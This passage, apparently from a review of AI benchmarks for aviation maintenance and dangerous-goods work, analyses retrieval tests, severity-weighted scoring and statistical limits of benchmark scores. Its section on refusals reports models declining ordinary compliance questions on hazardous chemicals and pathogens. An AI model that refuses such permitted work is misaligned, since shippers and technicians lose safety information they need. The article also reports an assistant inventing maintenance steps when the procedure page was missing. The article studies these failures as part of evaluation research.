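| 2 | Fault isolation, captain's heater | 3 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| 3 | General description of probe heating | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Removal of a galley oven | 0 | 2.32 | 0 |
| 5 | Wiring of the captain's heater | 2 | 2.58 | 0.77 |

The total is 3.17. The best possible order would give 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 1/2, or 4.76, so nDCG@10 is 0.66. Swapping the first two results would raise it to 0.90.

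Swapping the galley oven and the first officer's heater in the ranking would not change the score. For a technician, the heater is more dangerous as the top result because its procedure looks right. A maintenance benchmark should therefore also count how often a similar but wrong procedure ranks first.

### CAMB's tests of embedding models

Zhang and colleagues tested eight embedding models on CAMB's seven tasks. Mean scores ranged from 43.37 for m3e-large to 66.27 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The means leave out the fault trees and count the written questions twice, once for finding passages and once for ranking them. The baselines below are calculated from the published design.

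| Task | Measure | Range of scores (%) | Baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Chinese and English text | F1 | 22.1–81.4 | – |
| Grouping passages by chapter | V-measure | 72.9–87.3 | – |
| Matching faults to manual entries | F1 | 58.5–69.7 | 40 (always "match") |
| Finding passages for a question | nDCG@10 | 34.1–71.5 | – |
| Ordering ten passages | nDCG@10 | 65.1–95.3 | See below |
| Assigning a fault to a system | Accuracy | 18–33 | 4 (guessing) |
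| Choosing the answer to a question | Accuracy | 27.9–32.4 | 25 (guessing) |
| Fault trees | Accuracy | 18–32 | – |

On multiple-choice questions, the best embedding model beat blind guessing by only about 7 points, assuming four options per question. This is unsurprising because an embedding model presumably picks the option whose vector is closest to the question's, and "left electronic equipment bay" and "aft electronic equipment bay" are about equally close to a question about a power component. The result matters little in practice, because a language model would choose the answer instead.

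The embedding models' weak results on aircraft systems are harder to interpret. Language models scored 62–84% on the same 100 faults, but they could read the list of candidate systems. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how the embedding models chose a system. If they trained a small classifier on the vectors, it had fewer than four examples of each of the 27 systems, which would keep scores low even if the vectors were good.

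Zhang and colleagues conclude that embedding models capture similar meanings better than facts about maintenance. Their passage-finding test is the closest to what a technician needs, and there the best models did reasonably well. However, some of those models also helped to build the test, in the following steps:

1. Zhang and colleagues cut textbooks, manuals and repair cases into short passages and added the reference answers to the 202 written questions.
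2. For each question, several embedding models each fetched the ten passages they rated most similar.
3. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, sorted the combined list, and people scored the passages according to that order, from 5 for the best to −1 for the worst.

The article names four embedding models for the second step but later mentions five. Five is probably right, because the combined lists had up to 46 passages and four models could fetch at most 40. The same five models probably chose the false pairs in the matching task. A relevant passage that none of the five fetched has no score, so a model that finds it presumably gets no credit.

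All five likely selectors scored higher at finding passages than the three other models. They may be better models, but another test in the article suggests that CAMB is biased toward the models that selected its passages. To check their method, Zhang and colleagues ran the same eight models on a public set of medical questions. Conan-embedding-v1, which took no part in selecting passages for CAMB, came first on that set, 8 points ahead of the selector BGE-large-zh-v1.5. On CAMB, it came sixth, 8 points behind BGE. Aviation text may suit BGE better, so the reversal does not prove bias. Adding the three other models' top ten passages to the lists and scoring them would show whether the selection favored the selectors.

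In the matching task the bias could run the other way, because each selector picked the false entries it found hardest to distinguish from the true ones. The faults were divided evenly among the selectors, so each selector faced the false entries it had picked in only a fifth of the faults.

The ordering test lacks a clear baseline. Ten passages with relevance scores in equal steps from 5 to 1 would get an nDCG of about 86% in random order, because all ten are relevant. Six of the eight models scored below that. A common variant of the formula replaces each relevance score rel with 2^rel − 1, which lowers the random score to about 72%, still above the worst model's 65%. Either some models ordered passages worse than chance, or the scoring differed from the published description.

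Zhang and colleagues also announce two experiments in their introduction, one on adapting an embedding model to aviation text and one on giving retrieved passages to language models. The article reports no results for either, and its closing section lists better knowledge retrieval as future work. So CAMB does not yet show whether better search leads to better answers. Anyone who runs the second experiment should first remove the reference answers from the collection, or the search tool could retrieve them for the model.

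### Web search and section numbers in DGEval

Thomas and colleagues did measure how search changes answers, on three small models with thinking off or at its minimum.

| Model | Look-up, without → with search (%) | Multiple choice, without → with search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2 → 81.9 | 53.6 → 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9 → 87.8 | 65.9 → 72.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 → 69.3 | 57.9 → 51.0 |

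Search raised the average score on look-up items by 25.0 points and lowered the multiple-choice average by 0.3. The multiple-choice average includes a gain of 6.3 points for one model and a loss of 6.9 for another, each about three standard errors on 520 questions, so search probably helped the first model and harmed the second. This is evidence against Thomas and colleagues' suggestion that search adds nothing when a question requires reasoning over options already in the prompt.

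The difference between the two kinds of question may also come from what is online. Entries from the Dangerous Goods List are fairly easy to find, but the full Code is not, so a model searching for a stowage rule may find an old edition, the American rules or a forum post. Thomas and colleagues do not report which pages the models opened, so it is unclear whether they failed to find the rule or failed to recognise the governing source. For look-up items, searching multiplied Claude's cost by 538 but barely changed Gemini's.

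DGEval's section-naming test, in which the model usually saw the answer options, comes closer to the second ability. The mean score was 14.2%, and the highest was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 36.8%. Averages by subject ranged from 4.8% for container operations to 24.2% for general provisions.

These scores come from runs without search, so they show that models can't cite the Code from memory, something few practitioners could do. A wrong citation matters because it sends the reader to the wrong rule, although a reader who opens the cited section may notice the error. Thomas and colleagues did not repeat this part with search on. Doing so would have been more informative, since a model that has retrieved the page should be able to copy the section number.

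### Systems that search aircraft manuals

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2025) describes a system that retrieves maintenance tasks instead of generating instructions. It covers 8,229 tasks from Boeing 737 manuals and returns a ranked list of task titles. The technician then opens the chosen task in the airline's approved viewer. Jo's reason is that technicians must read the certified manual itself, even if a model's paraphrase means the same.

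The search first uses an embedding model to compare the query with each task's title and chapter headings, then a language model to reorder the best 50 candidates. The language model outputs only a list of numbers, so it can't invent a procedure. Titles change less often than procedures, so most revisions don't require a new index.

GPT-4o wrote 49,643 queries for the tasks, some with deliberate typing errors. With Llama 3.3 (70B) reordering the results, the right task came first for 79.2% of queries and in the top five for 91.6%, compared with 60.7% and 85.3% without reordering. Jo prefers the top-five figure because technicians routinely compare several similar tasks, but a top-five result still leaves the technician to choose the right one. Some failures involved tasks with almost identical titles, such as cleaning procedures for different stages of the work.

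Ten licensed technicians at a Korean airline then tried the system. They found the target in the top ten results in 95.9% of English searches and 86.0% of Korean ones, taking 18 seconds on average. Jo compares this with 6.35 minutes for an experienced technician using the usual methods, but the participants estimated that figure themselves. They had also seen the official title of each task before rewording it, so they knew what they were looking for, and a technician with only a crew report would need longer.

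Ha and colleagues built a system that does generate answers. Its source is the 961-page maintenance manual for the Cessna 172, a light aircraft. The system treats each page as a picture, so it can search diagrams and tables as well as text. It divides the page into small patches and gives each patch a vector, then does the same for each word or word fragment in the query. The page's score is

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (*q*ᵢ · *p*ⱼ)

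where *q*ᵢ is the vector for a piece of the query and *p*ⱼ the vector for a patch. Each piece of the query finds its best match on the page, and the system adds up the matches. GPT-4.1 then reads the five best pages and writes an answer.

For the test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 400 questions from the manual, 100 of each type in the table below. Two researchers in aircraft maintenance and two certified mechanics reviewed the questions. Recall is the share of the correct pages that the system returned.

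| Type of question | Recall, first page (%) | Recall, first five pages (%) | nDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures | 73.5 | 95.0 | 0.86 |
| Diagrams | 47.3 | 84.0 | 0.70 |
| Cautions and safety notes | 77.5 | 94.5 | 0.87 |
| Specifications | 77.5 | 100.0 | 0.90 |
| *All* | 69.0 | 93.4 | 0.83 |

Ha and colleagues give overall five-page recall as 93.37% in their results and 92.87% in their discussion. The four types average 93.4%, so the first number is right. Real questions would probably score lower, because the test questions often repeat the manual's wording. One asks for the figure showing "the 0.25-inch notch location at the door low point", a phrase few people would type when looking for a door seal.

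Diagrams did worst partly because their pages contain few words. A question about installing an attitude and heading unit failed because the right figure was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and did not name the unit. The text pages referred to the figure only as "Figure 201", a number that recurs in every chapter.

The evidence on the written answers is much weaker. Ha and colleagues scored 100 of them with BERTScore and report an average similarity of 87.2%, but they do not report how many were correct. BERTScore is as hard to interpret here as it was for the repair logs. Answers about diagrams and answers about procedures both scored 86.6%, although the system missed far more diagram pages than procedure pages.

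In one of their failures, the system was asked how to remove a VHF antenna. It returned page 338, which has only a diagram, but missed page 337, which has the procedure. GPT-4.1 then made up five steps from the diagram. It left out the manual's first step, switching off the master switch, and told the technician to disconnect the cable before removing the screws, the reverse of the manual's order. It should have said that the pages supplied did not contain the procedure.

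In another case, the system found the start of an installation procedure on page 333 but missed a caution on page 336. A person would have turned the pages to reach it. A search tool could avoid this kind of omission by always returning every page of a task.

The manual for the Lycoming IO-360-N1A engine names special tools but not ordinary ones, so a technician told to remove a bolt has to work out which socket fits. In *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, Ha and Islam (2026) looked up the hardware in the parts catalogue and built a table that links each task to its tools. A half-inch bolt, for example, needs a ¾-inch socket or wrench.

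Ha and Islam tested the system on eight questions covering 279 pages, and it returned the full set of tools for six. It listed no tools for general cleaning procedures, which need two hex keys, and missed two special tools for crankcase maintenance. Eight questions are too few to estimate the success rate, since anything from about 40% to 93% would fit this result. One answer also included an instruction to record measurements on a checklist for IO-390 engines, a different model. Ha and Islam do not comment on this mistake, which could come from the manual or from GPT-4.1.

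### What an open-book item should record

Neither the Cessna 172 questions nor DGEval's search trial separated the three abilities, because a question and an answer alone don't contain enough information to do so. The table shows a fuller record for the heater question, using invented details.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | "Captain's pitot heat is dead. What should the element read?" |
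| Manual and revision | AMM revision 48, with temporary revision 30-2 |
| Aircraft | Serial numbers 101 to 180 |
| Supporting passage | Task number, step 4 and the table on the following page |
| Competing passages | The same task for later serial numbers, and the old limits in revision 47 |
| Accepted answer | 10 to 14 ohms, with power off |
| Answer if the passage is missing | The pages supplied do not give the limits |

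The builder can then run each item three times. In the first run, the model searches the whole collection. In the second, it receives the supporting passage mixed with the competing ones, and in the third, it receives only the supporting passage. If accuracy is lower in the second run than in the third, this suggests that the model has trouble choosing the governing source. If it is lower still in the first run, this suggests a problem with the search. The model should also cite the passage it used, so that the builder can spot correct answers that came from memory. The builder could also change the limits in the supplied copy from 10–14 ohms to 20–24 ohms, since a model that still gives the original limits is not using the supplied text.

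Some items should have no answer in the manual. The Lycoming manual, for instance, refers technicians to a separate table of limits for checking the spring of the oil pressure relief valve. If asked about those limits, a model should name the latest revision of that table. If the limits depend on the aircraft and the question doesn't identify it, the model should ask for the serial number. If the text and the drawing disagree, as they did for the Beech trim drum, it should report the conflict and tell the technician to stop until the manufacturer resolves it.

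A model could do well on all these items by never giving a value, so the builder should publish separately how often the model invents an answer that is not in the manual and how often it fails to give one that is. The builder must also recheck every supporting passage whenever the manual is revised. If manufacturers do not allow the passages to be published, the builder can release the task and revision numbers instead, and airlines that hold the manuals can run the test themselves.

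## Weighting errors by their consequences

An assistant that can consult the manual will still make mistakes, and some matter far more than others. Suppose two models each answer 99 of 100 questions about a probe change correctly. One misspells "gasket" in its remaining answer, and the other gives ten times the right torque. If grading requires an exact match with the answer key, both score 99%, because plain accuracy measures only how many answers match.

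Similarity scores don't solve the problem, and they may barely change when a digit is wrong. When Ha and colleagues tested their Cessna 172 assistant, a correct torque range for a fitting scored 0.866. An answer about fuel-injection nozzles scored 0.870, although it left out the warning not to mix components from different nozzles.

Benchmark builders can account for the consequences of errors in three ways. A weighted average gives more marks to items where an error would do more harm. With a non-compensatory score, a model can fail because of one grave error, even if its other answers are right. Builders can also set a minimum score for each critical subject and fail any model that falls short in one of them. European aircraft maintenance licensing already uses subject minimums, so a strong mathematics paper can't make up for a weak one on maintenance practices.

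### Danger weights in DGEval

Thomas and colleagues use a weighted average based on their experts' danger ratings. The models' two weakest subjects, stowage and the separation of incompatible goods on board, were each rated 9 out of 10, so one might expect the weights to lower the scores noticeably.

The effect is small because the two subjects together carry only 12.2% of the weight, compared with 10% if all subjects counted equally. A model that failed every question on them and answered everything else correctly would score 87.8%, which is above the estimated human baseline of 83.8%.

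Weighting errors by their consequences often changes the average error rate very little. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) describes a 150-item test on building rules, with weights of 3 for life-safety items, 2 for compliance items and 1 for general items. The average weight is 2.57, so even if every error fell on a life-safety item, the weighted error rate would be 3/2.57, or 1.17, times the unweighted rate. Across 97 runs, the weighted rate was about 4% higher than the unweighted rate.

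Thomas and colleagues' ratings only partly support their claim that even the strongest model is weakest where errors are most dangerous. Classification procedures received the top rating of 10, yet they were among the easiest subjects for the models.

Minimum scores reveal weaknesses that the average hides. Ten of the 35 model configurations reached the training platform's 75% pass mark on the multiple-choice section. If each also had to reach 75% on the material for each of four jobs, two of the ten would fail:

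| Model and thinking setting | Overall (%) | Packers (%) | Ship loaders (%) | Ship operators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, max | 75.5 | 82.3 | 70.8 | 73.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, high | 76.1 | 83.9 | 73.2 | 72.9 |

Models scored lower on the courses for ship loaders and operators because those courses cover more stowage and segregation. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, scored 94.8% on the ship loaders' material, compared with 98.8% on the packers'.

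### The air traffic control study

The most developed non-compensatory score comes from air traffic control. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can extract the important information from a controller's radio instruction. They took 500 instructions from public recordings of American and European traffic. Five controllers labelled each instruction's actions, such as a climb or a change of frequency, and the fields that go with them. In "BAW123 climb flight level 250 after ALPHA", the fields are the aircraft's callsign, the altitude (about 25,000 feet) and the condition "after ALPHA".

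To set the weights, the researchers asked 40 controllers to rate from 0 to 10 how serious it would be to miss or misunderstand each kind of information. Callsigns, altitudes and runways averaged about 8.8 and received a weight of 1. Headings, waypoints and taxiways received 0.8. Conditions averaged 5.1 and received 0.5, and radio frequencies (3.9) and speeds (2.6) both received 0.4. The researchers themselves assigned 0.2 to the name of the control unit that the pilot should contact.

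Chang and colleagues then scored each action in two ways. Let *w*ᵢ be the weight of field *i*, and let *m*ᵢ be 1 if the model got that field right and 0 if it did not:

linear score = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

geometric score = exp(Σ *w*ᵢ ln(*ε* + *m*ᵢ) / Σ *w*ᵢ)

The linear score is an ordinary weighted average. The geometric score multiplies the fields instead of adding them, so one value near zero sharply lowers the result. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the formula includes a smoothing constant, *ε*, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.00001.

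In one of the paper's examples, the controller says "descend flight level 240" and the model extracts 250. The linear score is 0.68, so the altitude carries 32% of the weight. In the geometric formula, the correct fields contribute almost nothing, since ln(1.00001) is close to 0. The wrong altitude contributes ln(0.00001), or −11.5. Multiplying by 0.32 gives −3.7, so the geometric score is exp(−3.7), or about 0.02. In another example, the model confuses Singapore's ground controller with its tower. The linear score is 0.92 and the geometric score is 0.39.

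### How much depends on the smoothing constant

The published 0.02 is largely a consequence of the chosen constant. The table recalculates both examples from their linear scores:

| Smoothing constant | Wrong altitude | Wrong control unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| 0.00001 (published) | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| *Linear score* | 0.68 | 0.92 |

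Chang and colleagues report that varying the constant across four orders of magnitude leaves their scores and rankings unchanged. The rankings may well hold, but the scores must change whenever a model gets an action partly right. The score for the altitude error rises almost twentyfold from the first row to the third, where the constant also differs by four orders of magnitude. A builder who uses this formula should therefore choose the constant deliberately, for example by asking engineers how many marks an answer with one grave error deserves.

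The calculation also shows that, for a single action, the geometric score is almost exactly *ε* raised to the power of (1 − linear score). The two scores therefore always rank single-action outputs in the same order and differ only in how they space them.

The geometric score also does not fully prevent one part of an answer from offsetting another. Chang and colleagues score each action separately, then take a weighted average of the actions in a message. Suppose a controller tells a pilot to turn to heading 240 and contact the tower, and the model misses only the heading. The turn scores 0.006 and the contact scores 1. With the published action weights of 0.6 and 0.3, the message scores 0.34. Their worked example of this error gives 0.021 because it pools the fields of both actions instead of following the stated rule.

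### Agreement with controllers

To check the scores against expert judgement, Chang and colleagues had controllers rate 200 model outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the instruction's meaning. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the geometric score, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.44 with ordinary F1. F1 combines the share of labelled fields that the model found with the share of its labels that were right, and weights all fields equally. This is good evidence that losing one important field sharply lowers controllers' ratings, as it does the geometric score.

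Controllers also compared pairs of outputs, which Chang and colleagues built so that the output with the higher F1 had lost something critical. The geometric score agreed with the controllers' choice in 76% of pairs, the linear score in 64% and F1 in 41%. If every pair followed this design, controllers preferred the output with the critical loss in 41% of pairs, so they often disagreed with the researchers about which losses were critical.

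### Why the geometric scores are lower

GPT-5.4, the best of eight models given only the instructions and label definitions, had an F1 of 0.737 and a geometric score of 0.541. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.308 and 0.109. Chang and colleagues call the difference between the two measures a "semantic-safety gap" and conclude that ordinary scores overstate how reliable models are.

The controllers' weights explain almost none of the gap. GPT-5.4's linear score, which uses the same weights, was 0.774, higher than its F1. With equal weights for all fields, its geometric score would be 0.530 instead of 0.541, and the order of the eight models would not change.

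The choice of required fields matters much more. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's geometric score rose to 0.713. When they required only the core fields of each action, it rose to 0.737, the same as its F1. Missing conditions contributed to half of the action scores below 0.10. There is a good case for requiring conditions, because an aircraft told to climb after ALPHA may meet other traffic if it climbs earlier. But the gap between the geometric score and F1 then depends mainly on the decision to require this one field, which controllers rated in the middle of the severity scale.

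Some of the lost marks also come from formatting. The scoring program accepts a field only if the model marks exactly the right words. Models often put "turn left heading two eight zero" into a single label instead of separating the turn from the number, and so lose the mark for the heading. In 86 of 93 instructions with a numeric heading, GPT-5.4 kept the number in a relevant part of its output. A score meant to reflect consequences should not count this as an error, since a pilot or a program could still read the heading.

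Better prompts and training narrowed the gap. Adding rules and worked examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.487 to 0.707. Qwen3-8B scored 0.515 after ordinary training on labelled instructions and 0.686 after training that penalised errors in critical fields more heavily. The second training run also made three passes through the data instead of two, so the penalties may not explain all of the improvement.

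### Models that understate danger

The second half of the study concerns readbacks, in which a pilot repeats an instruction so that the controller can catch mistakes. Chang and colleagues built 1,000 of them, 100 for each of ten types. Three types are correct, including readbacks with harmless filler words. The other seven contain errors such as a wrong altitude or a missing condition. The model has to rate each readback as correct, high risk, critical or extreme.

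The main safety measure is how often a model rates an error below its true level. The published formula divides these cases by all readbacks, but the reported rates are probably shares of only the faulty readbacks in a half-size test. All 13 scores for spotting faulty readbacks are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be for 500 cases. Of the 13 understatement rates, 12 match whole numbers out of 350, the number of faulty readbacks in a set of that size.

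The table uses this reading. Its last column is what remains after subtracting correct and understated ratings, and it may include a few unusable answers.

| Model | Geometric score on instructions | Risk level right (%) | Errors rated too low (%) | All readbacks rated too high (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.338 | 48.5 | 45.9 | 19 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.343 | 53.0 | 4.9 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.057 | 24.4 | 3.1 | 73 |
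| Llama 3.1 (8B), after training | 0.697 | 93.6 | 8.0 | 1 |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus extract information almost equally well, but GPT-4o mini understates danger about nine times as often as Qwen-Plus. A buyer who looked only at extraction scores would miss this difference. However, Qwen-Plus exaggerates the danger of many readbacks, and a controller who receives constant false alarms may start to ignore them.

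The rate of understatement is misleading by itself, because a model that rated every readback "extreme" would never understate anything. Llama 3.1 (8B) had one of the lowest rates of understatement before training because it exaggerated so often. Training made it far more accurate but more than doubled that rate. A maintenance benchmark that asks models to rate the urgency of a defect should report both how often they understate it and how often they exaggerate it.

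### Refusals and omissions

A model can also avoid dangerous statements by refusing to answer. In DGEval, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused four questions about pathogens, inhalation toxicity and dibromomethane, an industrial chemical, at every thinking setting. GPT-5.5 refused the dibromomethane question and another about nitroglycerin. These were ordinary compliance questions, and people who ship such goods need the answers to handle them safely.

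The wording of a question can trigger a refusal. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 would not say whether the nerve agent tabun has an odour, although the models from other developers answered correctly. It also refused a question about a chemical-weapons precursor when given the compound's name, but answered when given its structural notation. Aircraft maintenance questions can also contain alarming terms, because engine fire extinguishers contain explosive cartridges and some hydraulic fluids injure skin and eyes.

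A low refusal rate is also a poor goal by itself. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark that includes requests about chemical weapons, treats refusing everything and refusing nothing as opposite faults. A benchmark builder can test for both by mixing legitimate questions about hazards with requests a model should decline, such as a request for help hiding damage from an inspector.

Medical benchmarks show how much harm omissions can cause. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in real requests for medical advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

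Graders easily overlook omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored harmful statements and harmful omissions separately on 60 medical scenarios. One model's detailed evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but a second model using a simpler rubric found none in 477 of them. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with the second model about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras blames the rubric, which gave a mild score to any refusal that directed the patient to usable help. A maintenance rubric could have the same flaw if it accepted "consult the manual" as an answer to every question.

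Builders can set a penalty for refusing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *k* points and a refusal loses *d* points. A model that is right with probability *p* has a higher expected score if it answers than if it refuses when *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) > −*d*, or *p* > (*k* − *d*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and no penalty for refusing, a model should answer only when its probability of being right is above 80%. That would suit a closed-book torque question, where declining is the right response to uncertainty. If a refusal loses 2 points and *k* is unchanged, the threshold falls to 40%, which might suit a question about first aid after contact with hydraulic fluid.

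### An illustrative maintenance rubric

The rubric below applies these ideas to one open-book task, installing a new pitot probe. All the values and points are invented for illustration, and licensed engineers would need to set the real ones from the manual.

| Field | Required content | Points | If missing | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Procedure for serial numbers 101 to 180 | 3 | No points | Fail |
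| Torque | 25 pound-inches | 3 | No points | Fail |
| Safety precaution | Heater breaker open and tagged | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| Required test | Leak check of the pressure line | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Part name | "Pitot probe" or an accepted synonym | 1 | No points | No points |

The rubric penalizes a missing torque value less than a wrong one because a technician who sees no value knows to look it up. But when an answer omits a precaution or test, such as the master-switch step that Ha and colleagues' assistant left out, nothing shows the technician that it is missing.

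Four answers, each with a single fault, show the difference between the scoring methods:

| Fault in the answer | Equal marks per field (%) | Weighted average (%) | With the fail rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspells the part name | 80 | 92 | 92% |
| Gives no torque | 80 | 75 | 75% |
| Gives a torque of 250 pound-inches | 80 | 75 | Fail |
| Omits the leak check | 80 | 83 | Fail |

With equal marks, all four answers get the same score. The weighted average scores the misspelling and the wrong torque differently, but it gives a wrong torque the same score as a missing one. It also scores the answer without a leak check higher than the one without a torque.

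The builder should publish the share of failed answers next to the average score of the rest. Counting each failure as a zero in the average would again let easy questions offset grave errors. The rubric could also deduct points for precautions that do not apply to the task, which would make it harder to pass by listing every conceivable warning.

### Objections to weighting

A fair criticism is that the weights are opinions. The 40 controllers rated a callsign as more important than a heading (8.8 against 7.2), but when they rated specific mistakes, they rated a wrong heading as worse than a wrong callsign (8.2 against 7.2). Thirty of the 40 worked in China, and controllers elsewhere might have answered differently.

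Weighting all errors equally is also a judgment, and a less plausible one, because it implies that a wrong part name matters as much as a wrong torque value. Benchmark builders can reduce their dependence on any one set of weights by publishing results under several sets and trusting only the conclusions that hold under all of them. If they use minimum scores and fail rules, they don't have to decide how many spelling mistakes equal one wrong torque value, although someone still has to decide which errors are serious.

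The harm from an error also depends on whether anyone catches it later. A leak check would probably reveal a loose pressure fitting but not an overtightened screw. In principle, the weight should be the harm multiplied by the chance that later checks miss the error. That chance is hard to estimate, and the checks may not be independent of the original error if the technician asks the same model which tests to run. Some errors also become harder to correct as work proceeds. Thomas and colleagues point out that if someone packs incompatible goods into one container, the danger stays with it through the port, the loading and the voyage. It is safer to rate severity as if no later check existed, and to reduce a rating only with evidence that a particular check works.

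The small number of critical items is the hardest limitation to overcome. If a model makes no grave errors on *n* independent items, its true rate of grave errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 50 items, that limit is 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300. Setting a minimum score for each subject also makes it more likely that a good model will fail by chance. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of ten subjects, and the results are independent, it has only a 60% chance of passing them all.

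CAMB's multiple-choice bank may already contain enough safety-critical questions to score separately. If an error on one question in twenty could endanger an aircraft, the bank would contain about 400 such questions. Engineers could label them and report the models' scores on them without writing any new questions.

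## What a score can justify in a regulated workplace

A benchmark score, even on a large set of safety-critical questions, shows only how a model answered those questions. An airline has to decide whether its technicians may use the model, for which tasks, and who will check the answers. The score is evidence for that decision but can't settle it alone, partly because the errors that matter most are rare.

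### A clean run of 300 questions

After *n* questions without a serious error, a model's true rate of such errors could still be about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 questions. Statisticians call this limit the rule of three, and it follows from a short calculation. If the true rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that remains possible satisfies

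(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The rule applies only when there are no serious errors. One serious error in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%.

To show a serious-error rate below one in 100,000, an airline would need about 300,000 questions and no serious error on any of them. At the prices Thomas and colleagues paid for DGEval, running that many questions would cost about $2,600 with Gemini 3.1 Pro and $21,000 with GPT-5.5, both at their high thinking settings. But if an expert needed 24 minutes to check each question, the checking would take 120,000 hours, or roughly 70 years of full-time work.

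A perfect score on a small test is weak evidence that a model rarely makes mistakes. Thomas and colleagues write that human oversight must remain until models consistently score 100% in every operationally sensitive area. Their multiple-choice section averages 26 questions per subject, and a model that answered all 26 correctly could still have an error rate of 11%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100% on the packers' material at its low thinking setting but 98.8% at both higher settings.

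### Real queries and benchmark questions

The rule of three also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what people will ask, which is rarely true of a benchmark. On Pre-Flight, the 31 models that Brooker and Hughes analysed failed on average 22.7% of the questions on international ground operations, which make up half the benchmark, and 53.0% of those on US regulations, which make up a sixth. The overall failure rate of 28.4% would be too low for an American airline whose staff asked mainly about FAA rules, even after allowing for errors in the answer key.

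Benchmark builders also remove awkward questions. Thomas and colleagues left out entries in the Dangerous Goods List that have several variants, because their answers would be ambiguous. But a shipper might ask a chatbot precisely because they don't know which variant applies. Maintenance technicians seldom ask about what they already know, so their questions are probably harder than a sample from the syllabus.

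An airline could avoid much of this problem by recording the questions its technicians ask, drawing a random sample and having licensed engineers write the answers. The sample would represent that airline's questions until its fleet or its technicians' habits changed.

### From wrong answers to accidents

A model's error rate doesn't measure how often it will cause accidents, because people can catch mistakes before they do harm. Suppose an assistant answers 10,000 queries a month and gets 2% of them wrong. If one wrong answer in ten would be dangerous to follow, there are 20 dangerous answers a month. If technicians catch 80% of these when they consult the manual, four get through. Later inspections might catch three of the four, and the last might not cause an accident.

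Technicians may not keep catching 80% of dangerous answers. Suppose a better model cuts the number of dangerous answers from 20 to 10, but technicians who have grown used to good answers now catch only half of them. Five get through instead of four, although the benchmark score has improved. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that people may trust an AI system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

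The airline also needs to know how often technicians make dangerous mistakes without the assistant. An assistant that lets one error a month through could still improve safety if it prevents three others.

### How a score goes out of date

Contamination can make a score too high, and Brooker and Hughes concede that they can't rule it out for Pre-Flight. Its 300 questions have been in a public collection since March 2025, and people had downloaded them 11,416 times by June 2026.

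The strong results of small, older models are poor evidence of contamination, though Brooker and Hughes see them as consistent with some. GPT-4 Preview (January 2024) and GPT-4o (November 2024) scored 66.0% and 73.3%. Both versions came out before the questions joined the collection, so they more likely learned the subject from public manuals, which is legitimate knowledge. Scores from models released since then are harder to trust, as are CAMB scores from models released after it became public in August 2025.

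A builder can test for contamination by writing new questions to the same blueprint and giving both sets to an old model and a new one. If the new questions are simply harder, both models should lose marks. But if the old model falls from 73% to 70% and the new one from 83% to 72%, the new model's extra loss of 8 points would suggest that it had memorised some of the old questions. With 300 questions in each set, that extra loss is a little over two standard errors.

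Rule changes also make a benchmark out of date. DGEval follows Amendment 42-24 of the dangerous-goods code, which expires at the end of 2027. Thomas and colleagues estimate that this amendment changed less than 0.5% of the previous text. If the next one changes as much, it might affect about eight of DGEval's 1,678 questions. A model could miss all eight and lose only about half a percentage point, so a high score would not show that its answers reflect the new rules. DGEval may contain even fewer such questions, because the training company keeps most questions about specific amendments in a separate refresher course.

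The model can change too. Developers update and retire models, and an airline may alter the thinking setting, the instructions or the search tool. Pre-Flight's leaderboard lists what appears to be the same model, Llama 4 Scout, at 71.7% in an earlier run and 74.3% in a later one. The eight-question difference could come from chance, a corrected answer key or a different host. Brooker and Hughes had not yet rerun 13 of their 44 models on the current version of the questions.

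### Public and secret questions

Brooker and Hughes publish Pre-Flight's 300 questions as an "easy" tier and are developing a harder tier that they will withhold. Thomas and colleagues keep all of DGEval's questions and answers secret. They plan a server where users who sign a licence agreement can submit a model's answers for scoring.

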